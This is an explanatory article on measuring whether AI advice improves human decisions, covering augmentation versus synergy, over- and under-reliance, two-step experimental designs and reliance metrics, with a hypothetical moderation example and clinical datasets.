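# Measuring Whether AI Assistance Improves Human Decisions

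## Why an accurate AI may not improve decisions

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a doctor reads a scan with a program's diagnosis beside it, or a content moderator sees a program's label on a post and decides whether the post stays up. Developers usually report how often such a system is right by itself. A hospital or company that buys one needs to know whether the people who use it decide better than they did before, and the system's accuracy is often a poor guide to that.

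To measure the effect of AI assistance, researchers compare up to three ways of deciding the same cases: people decide without AI (the human alone), the AI's answer stands as the decision (the AI alone), or people see the AI's output and then make the final decision (the assisted human). Researchers score these decisions against a ground truth, the answer treated as correct. This might be a biopsy result or the ruling of a panel of senior moderators, though the panel can also be wrong. Augmentation means that the assisted human does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the assisted human does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use these two terms in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. Many other researchers, including Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*,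 call synergy "complementarity".

Reliance is what a person does with the AI's advice, and researchers measure it by whether the final decision follows that advice. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) draws this distinction and defines trust as expecting a system to help with some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a moderator with a quota may accept an AI's labels without checking them, despite thinking they are poor.

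### One thousand flagged posts

In a hypothetical case, users of a social network have flagged 1,000 posts, and a moderator must decide whether each one breaks the rules. An AI classifies the same posts. The company knows the right answer for every post and what the moderator would have decided without the AI.

| Who is right before any advice | Posts | Assisted moderator right |
|---|---|---|
| Both moderator and AI | 700 | 700 |
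| Only the moderator | 100 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 150 | 70 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 |

The moderator alone is right on 800 of the 1,000 posts (80%), and the AI alone is right on 850 (85%). At least one of them is right on 950 posts, so someone who always knew which to believe would score 95%. The actual moderator doesn't always know, and scores 83% after seeing the AI's label and reconsidering.

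The moderator and the AI agree on 750 posts, so the moderator has no reason to change those answers, of which 700 are right and 50 are wrong. They disagree on the other 250. The moderator is initially right on 100 of these, but switches to the AI's wrong answer on 40, which is over-reliance. The AI is right on the remaining 150, but the moderator rejects its answer on 80, which is under-reliance, and accepts it on 70. Overall, the moderator loses 40 right answers and gains 70, which raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. This is augmentation, because the moderator does better with the AI than without it, but not synergy, because the AI alone would have scored 85%.

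*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people working without AI answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and the AI model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so a perfect choice between their answers would have scored 78.0%. When people were shown up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, their accuracy was 61.7%, lower than that of people alone or the model alone.

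Accuracy changed more on some questions than it did on average. On questions that the model by itself got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it, while on questions that the model got right, it was 7.3 points higher with help. With a second form of assistance, in which the model Gemini split each question into smaller tasks, overall accuracy was 64.5%, two points above people alone. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, however, accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. Shi and colleagues present these as observational comparisons between conditions, not causal effects, so the exact size of the drop warrants some caution, but it appeared with both methods, which makes it harder to dismiss.

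### What the AI's accuracy leaves open

The company could not have predicted 83% from the 85% figure alone, because that figure doesn't measure how the moderator will respond to the AI. Suppose the moderator keeps *k* of the 100 answers on which only the moderator was right, and adopts *m* of the 150 on which only the AI was right. The assisted moderator is then right on 700 + *k* + *m* posts. A moderator who ignores the AI has *k* = 100 and *m* = 0, and is right on 80% of posts. One who always follows it has *k* = 0 and *m* = 150, and is right on 85%. With the same AI, a moderator who switches answers whenever only the moderator was right, and refuses to switch whenever only the AI was right, has *k* = *m* = 0 and falls to 70%.

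AI advice can leave people worse off than no advice, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls impairment. In the paper's model, one cause is double counting. If a moderator and the AI both react to the same word in a post, the AI's label adds little evidence, and a moderator who treats the label as an independent second opinion gives that word too much weight.

The two accuracies also don't determine how often the moderator and the AI err on the same posts. Suppose the moderator is still right on 80% of posts and the AI on 85%, and the AI is right on every post that the moderator gets right. Both are then right on 800 posts, only the AI on 50 and neither on 150, so choosing between their answers cannot beat 85%. If instead they never err on the same post, both are right on 650 posts, only the moderator on 150 and only the AI on 200, and always choosing the correct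 answer would reach 100%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes this point in general terms and cites an earlier proof that a rule for combining two judgements cannot in general reach synergy if it uses only each side's overall accuracy.

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe comes close to a direct test, because the AI was 73% accurate on each task, and the interface and pool of participants were also the same. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, four points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, seventeen points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ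 in other ways that could explain the results.

A more accurate AI can make the results worse. People who work with a system learn where it fails, and Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update may invalidate what they have learned. Suppose an update to the moderation AI corrects 60 posts and introduces errors on 30 others, raising its accuracy from 85% to 88%. If the moderator has stopped checking posts like those 30, all 30 become wrong decisions. The moderator has also learned to overrule the AI on posts like the 60, so the corrections help only where the moderator stops doing so. If the moderator stops on fewer than 30 of them, the assisted moderator does worse than before the update.

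A year later, the same group extended the argument in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which modelled a user who either accepts a recommendation or redoes the task with some effort. Such a user accepts only when the AI is confident enough, so the AI's accuracy on the remaining cases doesn't affect the outcome. A system that is less accurate overall, but confident and right on more cases, may therefore serve the user better. The study had no human participants. Training the AI to benefit the team raised expected utility on most datasets, but utility computed from actual outcomes fell on all four real datasets. The work shows that a less accurate AI could serve users better, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

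### From clinical prediction to human-AI teams

The comparison between people and formulas is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether a clinician's judgement or a statistical rule better predicts what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will offend again on parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl confined the question to problems with few possible outcomes, assumed that both sides had the same data, and scored them on average over many cases. About 20 such studies existed at the time, and the statistical method did as well or better in every one, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Their later count covered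 136 studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician, although in most of those 8 the clinician had more information. Meehl knew that a person may notice what a formula cannot. A table might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, and a clinician who has heard that the professor broke a leg will rightly disregard it. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they claim such an exception, so that "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht notes that Meehl never wanted to do away with clinicians, though many readers thought he was calling for that. But his comparison did not include a clinician who has seen the formula's answer and may overrule it.

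That third figure is the central one in research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, in which operators rely on it too much and fail to monitor it, from disuse, in which they neglect it, often because it has raised too many false alarms. As examples of misuse, Lee and See cite pilots who did not intervene while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course until it ran aground. Their examples of disuse include paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. They wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which for advice means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argued that people and AI often do best together when each knows when to complement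 the other. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made synergy the standard for such teams. They reexamined earlier studies which reported that people decide better when the AI explains its recommendations. In one of these, people alone identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy and people with the AI reached 74.6%, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. The other studies in their table showed the same pattern.

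### Which comparison to make

Those earlier studies had found augmentation, and whether that counts as success depends on the alternative. Sometimes law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. If a judge must decide on bail, the court wants to know whether judges decide better with the AI's advice than without it. Augmentation is then the right standard, as Vaccaro and colleagues accept. Similarly, a company legally required to have a person review flagged posts can count the moderator's rise in accuracy from 80% to 83% as a gain. The AI's 85% is still worth reporting, because it shows that the moderator could have done better by accepting every label.

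If the company is free to automate, the same 83% is a poor result. It would be paying moderators to lower accuracy by two points, provided that the AI does as well in daily use as it did on the scored posts. The standard here is synergy, which requires assisted humans to beat both humans alone and the AI alone. This is harder than beating humans alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, assisted humans on average beat humans alone but not the better of human and AI. The two standards differ only when the AI alone is more accurate than the human alone, because otherwise beating the human also means beating the AI.

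Synergy is also a relative measure, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to treating it as sufficient. A moderator at 55% and an AI at 58% who together reach 60% have achieved synergy, but they still get four posts in ten wrong. An average may also hide unequal treatment, for instance if the moderator's errors fall overall but rise on posts by one group of users. The gain may also require more time and effort. Three extra percentage points may not justify spending twice as long on each post to weigh the AI's label, while advice that halved the time and left accuracy unchanged at 80% could be well worth using.

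Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth keeping in the process even when the AI is more accurate and cheaper, if that person catches rare errors with very bad consequences. In the moderation example, the advice removed 70 errors and added 40. Suppose the 70 were takedowns of harmless jokes and the 40 were threats left up. If leaving up a threat does twice the harm of taking down a joke, the advice raised accuracy by three points but increased the total harm.

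## Experiments that record decisions before and after AI advice

The company could count the moderator's 40 lost answers and 70 gained ones only because it knew what the moderator would have decided without the AI. Researchers usually get this information with a two-step design. Participants decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from one another. They call it a judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor gives an opinion. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used the two-step design.

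*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes one such trial screen by screen. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their confidence from 1 to 7. The AI's prediction then appears with a short written explanation, and the participant has to identify the features the AI highlighted, to check that they have read the explanation. Finally, the participant predicts again and rates their confidence again. The second rating can show that the AI influenced the participant even when their answer stays the same, for instance when the AI agrees with a hesitant participant who then becomes certain.

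### Eight patterns

The first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) used these patterns to separate an AI's good influence from its bad influence. The table below describes each pattern and gives counts for the 1,000 flagged posts and for an experiment that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions, first alone and then with an AI tool.

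| First answer | AI | Final answer | What happened | Posts | Endoscopy decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The person keeps an error that the AI shares | 50 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person drops an error that the AI shares | 0 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejects right advice and keeps an error | 80 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person corrects an error after right advice | 70 | 827 |
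| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gives up a right answer after wrong advice | 40 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 60 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person drops a right answer that the AI shares | 0 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | The person keeps a right answer that the AI shares | 700 | 6,464 |
| Total | | | | 1,000 | 10,580 |

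The endoscopists were right in 77% of their first diagnoses and 80% of their final ones, and the AI was right in 73%. Cabitza and colleagues' names for the patterns are easy to misread. For example, they call it "beneficial over-reliance" when someone corrects an error after the AI gives the right advice.

Researchers also disagree about how to count over-reliance. Many look only at the AI's advice and the final answer, and count any wrong final answer after wrong advice. By that count, the moderator over-relies on 90 of the 150 posts that the AI gets wrong, or 60%. But the moderator had already made the same mistake on 50 of those 90 before seeing the advice. If over-reliance requires a right first answer, only the 100 posts that the moderator first got right count, and the moderator over-relies on 40 of them, or 40%. For the endoscopists, the two rates are 58% and 36%. Two papers could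 therefore report very different over-reliance rates from the same data.

Both counts depend on how a decision turned out, so a moderator who sensibly accepts a label that happens to be wrong is still classed as over-relying. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing people with an ideal user of the same advice.

In the moderation example, nobody changes an answer that the AI shares. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) assumed this after a pre-study in which none of ten students changed an answer that matched the advice. To save time, its main experiment showed advice only when it differed from the participant's first answer. The endoscopists, however, did change such answers. If each diagnosis had two options, as Campagner and colleagues' framework assumes, they changed their answer after seeing that the AI agreed with it in 418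 decisions, about 5% of the cases of agreement. Those changes produced 72 of the 359 right answers that the endoscopists gained overall. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a second look at a clip can be enough to change a diagnosis. To find out how many, researchers would need a group that answers twice without advice.

### Agreement with the AI

A simpler measure is the share of final answers that match the AI's. In their review, Raees and Papangelis found eight studies that reported this share and eight that reported how often participants changed their answer after seeing the advice.

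After seeing the labels, the moderator agrees with the AI on 860 of the 1,000 posts, but the two already agreed on 750 before the moderator saw any label, so the 860 overstates the moderator's reliance on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also objects that agreement does not separate people who relied on the AI from people who had reached the same judgement themselves. Some agreement is also due to chance. Two judges who answer yes-or-no questions with unrelated errors, one right 80% of the time and the other 85%, agree on about 71% of them (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15). Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing appropriate reliance*, found that most existing measures concern agreement, and proposed others that allow for chance.

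Counting changes of answer excludes cases where the person already agreed with the AI, but it does not measure whether the changes were correct. The moderator switched to the AI's answer on 110 posts and ended with 83% accuracy. With the same number of switches and the same 86% agreement with the AI, accuracy would have been 91% if all the switches had been right and 71% if only 10 had been.

### Two ratios

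Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that keep good and bad switches apart. Both concern only the cases in which either the person or the AI is right at first, but not both:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

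A perfect user scores 100% on both measures. The moderator corrects 70 of 150 wrong answers (47%) and keeps 60 of 100 right ones (60%). The endoscopists corrected 827 of 1,078 wrong answers (77%) and kept 954 of 1,494 right ones (64%).

Schemmer and colleagues left out cases where the first answer and the advice match. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final answer differs from both, they doubt that the change reflects reliance at all. The ratios therefore leave out changes like the 418 the endoscopists made.

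In their own experiment, 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it most.

| | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Kept a right answer after wrong advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator (hypothetical) | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Endoscopists | 77% | 64% | 36% |
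| Hotel reviews, AI's answer only | 30% | 72% | 28% |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 39% | 69% | 31% |

Participants who saw only the AI's answer switched to it 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong (first and last columns). Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, which is hard to accept when the two rates are so close. Participants mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong, and someone who ignores all advice scores 100% on relative self-reliance. Discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, shows up as a gap between the two switching rates. The endoscopists had a wide gap, 77% against 36%. Participants who saw the highlighted words had a gap of eight points, although only the rise in the first column reached significance, and then barely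 (p = 0.05).

Even a wide gap need not mean that people are judging the AI. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so a participant who switches whenever they feel unsure will correct many errors if they tend to feel unsure when they are wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and found that participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they had been more confident in their own (odds ratio 0.58). In an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, found that participants who overestimated their own performance tended to under-rely on the AI.

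### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far they move by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a moderator expects users to flag 4,000 posts next week, the AI predicts 6,000, and the moderator then revises the estimate to 4,500. The weight of advice is 500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who averages the two numbers scores 0.5.

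The formula can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had predicted 4,020 and the moderator had moved to 4,100, the weight would be 100 ÷ 20 = 5, and a few such trials can dominate an average. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Values above 1 mean that the person moved past the advice, and values below 0 mean that they moved away from it. Limiting the weights to the range from 0 to 1 makes the average steadier but hides such behaviour. For example, seeing the AI's 6,000 might have reminded the moderator of an election that week and led them to predict 7,000, but the limit would reduce the weight from 1.5 to 1, as if they had simply adopted the AI's estimate.

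*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research finding that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, although clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed at first. An average weight of 0.3 on the advice may therefore depend partly on how far the AI's estimates were from the participants' first estimates. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy, since a weight of 0.25 is too low if the AI is right and too high if the first estimate was right.

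A single weight cannot show how much each of two advisors influenced a person. If one AI recommends a number above the person's first estimate and another recommends one below it, the person may take both seriously and still not change the estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants make some forecasts with a company's AI alone, some with a personal AI alone, and some with both.

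People choosing treatments can also move towards advice without adopting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) arranged the options on a grid by fluid volume and dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Some participants chose a treatment next to one the AI had mentioned, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor. Recording only whether participants chose the AI's exact treatment would have missed this influence.

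### The effect of answering first

All of these measures need a first answer, and giving one may change how people treat the advice that follows. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested asking for a first answer as a way to reduce over-reliance. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, helped with most of the questions. In two designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three other designs used cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick judgements so that they think for themselves. Participants answered first and could then update their answer in one of these designs, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion in another, and had to click a button to see it in the third.

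When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. The 48% figure pools all three forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of answering first. On the full task, where participants had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, over-reliance was 30% without forcing and 26% with it, and the difference was not significant.

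Forcing reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing, compared with 8% when the suggestion appeared at once and 49% without AI. Over all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as with AI but no forcing (56%), and both were higher than without AI (42%).

If answering first makes people more careful, then two-step experiments understate over-reliance in settings where people see the AI's output from the start. They may also exaggerate under-reliance, because people can become attached to an answer once they have given it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this attachment could explain why their participants corrected so few errors, and concede that the two-step procedure "changes the task itself". *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that experiments that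 show the advice immediately can instead make over-reliance artificially high, because participants have less reason to engage with the question.

Both worries are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the work the experiment is meant to represent. A two-step experiment suits the case of a student who tries a problem before asking a chatbot. It is a poor guide to how often a moderator accepts bad labels when the AI's label is already beside each post the moderator opens. Even if an experiment follows the same sequence as the real work, its results may not carry over. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) notes that many clinical tools that offer a second opinion have failed to save time or improve accuracy outside the laboratory.

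### Separate groups with and without AI

In a one-step design, participants see the case and the AI's advice together and answer once. Since nobody answers before seeing the advice, researchers need a separate group that works without AI, and they assign people to the two groups at random. The difference in accuracy between the groups estimates the effect of assistance on people who see the advice from the start. Only 4 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used one-step designs, often alongside two-step ones.

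Researchers can also split the comparison by whether the AI was right. In the moderation example, an unaided group would be right on 67% of the 150 posts that the AI gets wrong, and an assisted group on 40%. On the 850 posts that the AI gets right, the figures would be 82% and 91%. These differences measure only the net effect of wrong advice and of right advice. On the clips that the AI got wrong, the endoscopists' accuracy fell from 52% to 42%, a net loss of 295 right answers. Comparing two separate groups with those accuracies would have revealed the net loss, but not that 540 answers changed from right to wrong and 245 from wrong to right.

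A one-step experiment without an unaided group can still compare two versions of the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations increased appropriate reliance, scored from the final decision, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The explanations made participants follow the AI more, by an amount that did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

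| | Two-step design | One-step design with an unaided group |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of advice on average accuracy | Yes, for people who have already answered | Yes, for people who see the advice at once |
| Which answers each person changed | Yes | No |
| The two ratios | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | Answering first may change reliance | Gains and losses can cancel out |

An experiment with three groups would combine the strengths of both designs. One group works alone, one sees the advice at once, and one answers before seeing it. Comparing the last two groups estimates the effect of answering first. Comparing the first group's answers with the third group's initial answers provides a check on effort, since people who expect help may try less hard on their first answer, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tried to prevent this by offering one bonus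 for correct answers before the advice and another for correct answers after it. Schemmer and colleagues instead suggest training a model on answers from people who worked alone and using it to predict what each assisted person would have answered without help. This avoids asking for a first answer, but any error in the prediction becomes an error in measured reliance.

### Cases, AI errors and payment

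Researchers sometimes make the AI wrong more often than usual so that they can study how people respond to wrong advice. The AI in the hotel experiment was right on 86% of reviews, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that participants saw it fail on half of them. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice. A rough calculation suggests that this selection caused the drop. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, the two ratios had stayed the same, and first answers had been equally accurate whether or not the AI was right, then right advice would have corrected about 11% of all answers and wrong advice would have spoiled about 2%, a gain of nine points. The ratios are therefore more useful than the change in accuracy, because a reader can combine them with the error rate of a real system. The ratios may also change, however,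 because people may follow an AI more readily if they rarely see it fail.

The kind of error the AI makes matters as well as the number. In 7 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, the AI was simulated, so the researchers chose its errors. Whenever Buçinca and colleagues' AI made an error, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Participants could catch this by comparing the picture with the AI's list of ingredients, which may be much easier than catching a subtle misreading of a scan.

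Question order can also distort the results. Participants may begin to ignore the advice if the AI makes three errors at the start, or miss those errors if they come at the end, because they may have stopped checking by then. In *Knowing About Knowing*, the AI gave correct advice on four questions in each batch of six, and the researchers shuffled the batches and the questions within them. Shuffling spreads order effects evenly across the group, but each person's answers still depend on the order they saw.

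Individual scores are unreliable when each person judges only a few cases. In the hotel experiment each participant judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. Participants' first answers were right a little over half the time, so only about four reviews counted towards an average participant's relative self-reliance, and a single decision could move that person's score by 25 points. Group averages are steadier, but researchers should be wary of using such data to classify individuals as over-reliant or not.

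Participants also need a reason to decide carefully. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of €5.83. Buçinca and colleagues gave $3 to the best performer in each batch of participants, and had to exclude 49 of their 260 recruits, mostly for choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review relied on laypeople, often for tasks outside their expertise. A doctor has far more to lose by accepting a wrong diagnosis than a crowd worker does by accepting a wrong answer about a hotel review, but the doctor may also have many patients waiting, so it isn't obvious which of them would check more carefully.

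### People and cases in the analysis

The endoscopy experiment produced 10,580 decisions, but from only 21 endoscopists and 504 clips. Decisions by the same endoscopist resemble each other because some people defer to the AI more than others do. Decisions about the same clip also resemble each other. If the AI and most of the endoscopists misjudge a misleading clip, that one clip adds many errors to the data. An analyst who treats the decisions as independent will report far too much certainty.

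The usual remedy is a statistical model that lets the tendency to follow advice vary by person and difficulty vary by case. Researchers often include the variation between people but omit the variation between cases. Buçinca and colleagues' model allowed for differences between participants but not between meals, and the analysis of the 206 trials on confidence, which came from 27 people, grouped the trials by person. Such results support conclusions about how other people would handle the same cases. To generalise to new cases, researchers must also treat the cases as a sample and include enough of them. If a thousand participants all judge the same six AI errors, the study provides good evidence about those errors but little about others.

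## When a person and an AI together can beat both

A two-step experiment records whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer are right, and so gives a count for each of eight possible patterns. Each pattern can be written as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. P(101) is the share of cases in which the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, and P(010) is the share in which the person rejects right advice and keeps a wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues used these patterns to work out exactly when synergy occurs.

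### The exact condition

Each of the three accuracies is the sum of four patterns:

- Assisted human = P(001) + P(011) + P(101) + P(111)
- AI alone = P(010) + P(011) + P(110) + P(111)
- Human alone = P(100) + P(101) + P(110) + P(111)

Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the assisted human's cancels P(011) and P(111), and leaves P(001) + P(101) − P(010) − P(110). Subtracting the human's accuracy leaves P(001) + P(011) − P(100) − P(110). Synergy requires both results to be above zero, which means that both of these must hold:

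- To beat the AI: P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)
- To beat the human: P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The left side of the first line is the share of right overrides minus the share of wrong ones, where an override means the person disagrees with the AI and keeps their own answer. The left side of the second line is the same difference for switches to the AI's answer. The right side of both lines covers cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. It is the share in which the person drops a right answer minus the share in which they drop a wrong one. If people never change an answer that the AI shares, the right side is zero, and synergy requires only that overrides and switches are each right more often than wrong.

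The moderator with 1,000 flagged posts never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The moderator rightly overrides the AI on 60 posts and wrongly on 80, so the assisted moderator scores 20 posts below the AI. The moderator rightly switches to the AI's answer on 70 posts and wrongly on 40, so the assisted moderator scores 30 posts above the moderator alone. To beat the AI as well, the moderator would have to get at least 21 more posts right, either by accepting right advice or by keeping answers that were already right.

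The two margins always differ by the gap between the AI's accuracy and the human's, which is 50 posts here. When the AI is more accurate than the human, a team that beats the AI also beats the human alone, so only the first line needs checking.

### Why different errors matter

The moderator can improve on the AI only on posts where the moderator is right and the AI is wrong, and a more accurate AI may leave few of those. Suppose the company buys a new AI that is right on 900 posts, including 780 of the 800 that the moderator gets right alone. Only the moderator is now right on 20 posts, and only the AI on 120. If the moderator keeps right answers and accepts right advice at the same rates as before, the final score is 780 + 12 + 56 = 848. That is higher than the old score of 830, but it is 52 below the new AI's score alone, while the old gap was 20. To beat the new AI while keeping those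 12 answers, the moderator could reject right advice on at most 11 of the 120 posts, compared with 59 of 150 for the old AI.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a related proof from 2022 by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi. In their model, the combined error rate on each kind of case is a weighted average of the person's and the AI's. An average cannot be lower than both figures, so the combination can beat both only by relying more on the person for some kinds of case and more on the AI for others. If a moderator is right on 90% of jokes and 70% of threats, and the AI is right on 70% of jokes and 90% of threats, following whichever is better on each kind gives 90% overall. If one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind, the combination cannot beat both in this model.

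People often don't know how accurate an AI is on their own task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a forecaster in that position can still be sure of gaining from it. Their forecaster knows how accurate their own predictions are and how the AI's predictions relate to them, but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. If the AI does not tend to err in the same direction as the forecaster, a gain is guaranteed. The forecaster takes the part of the AI's prediction that their own prediction does not already account for, and adjusts by a small fixed fraction of it. If the two do tend to err in the same direction, this works only when

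largest possible covariance of the errors < smallest possible covariance of the AI's prediction with the truth × share of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions that is error

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4 and half of the variation in the forecaster's predictions is error, the covariance between their errors must be below 0.2 to guarantee a gain. The limit is stricter for better forecasters. If only a quarter of the variation is error, it falls to 0.1. When Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on real forecasting and social science questions, the errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Even the guaranteed gain is only augmentation, meaning an improvement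 over the human alone.

Synergy may also be temporary. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models what happens as an AI improves while the share of its information that the person already has stays fixed. If the overlap is small, assisted people at first do better than either unassisted people or the AI alone, but later the AI alone does best. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, a better one produces synergy, and a still better one should work alone. If the overlap is large, assistance is never the best choice. The AI alone eventually does best in every case because the people in the model keep double counting the shared evidence. People who learned to allow for the overlap could keep the synergy for longer.

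### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to decisions from earlier experiments with clinicians. In the table below, an override means the clinician kept a first answer that the AI contradicted, and a switch means the clinician abandoned such an answer.

| Dataset | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Assisted clinicians | Overrides, right / wrong | Switches, right / wrong | Synergy |
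|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | Yes |
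| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | Yes |

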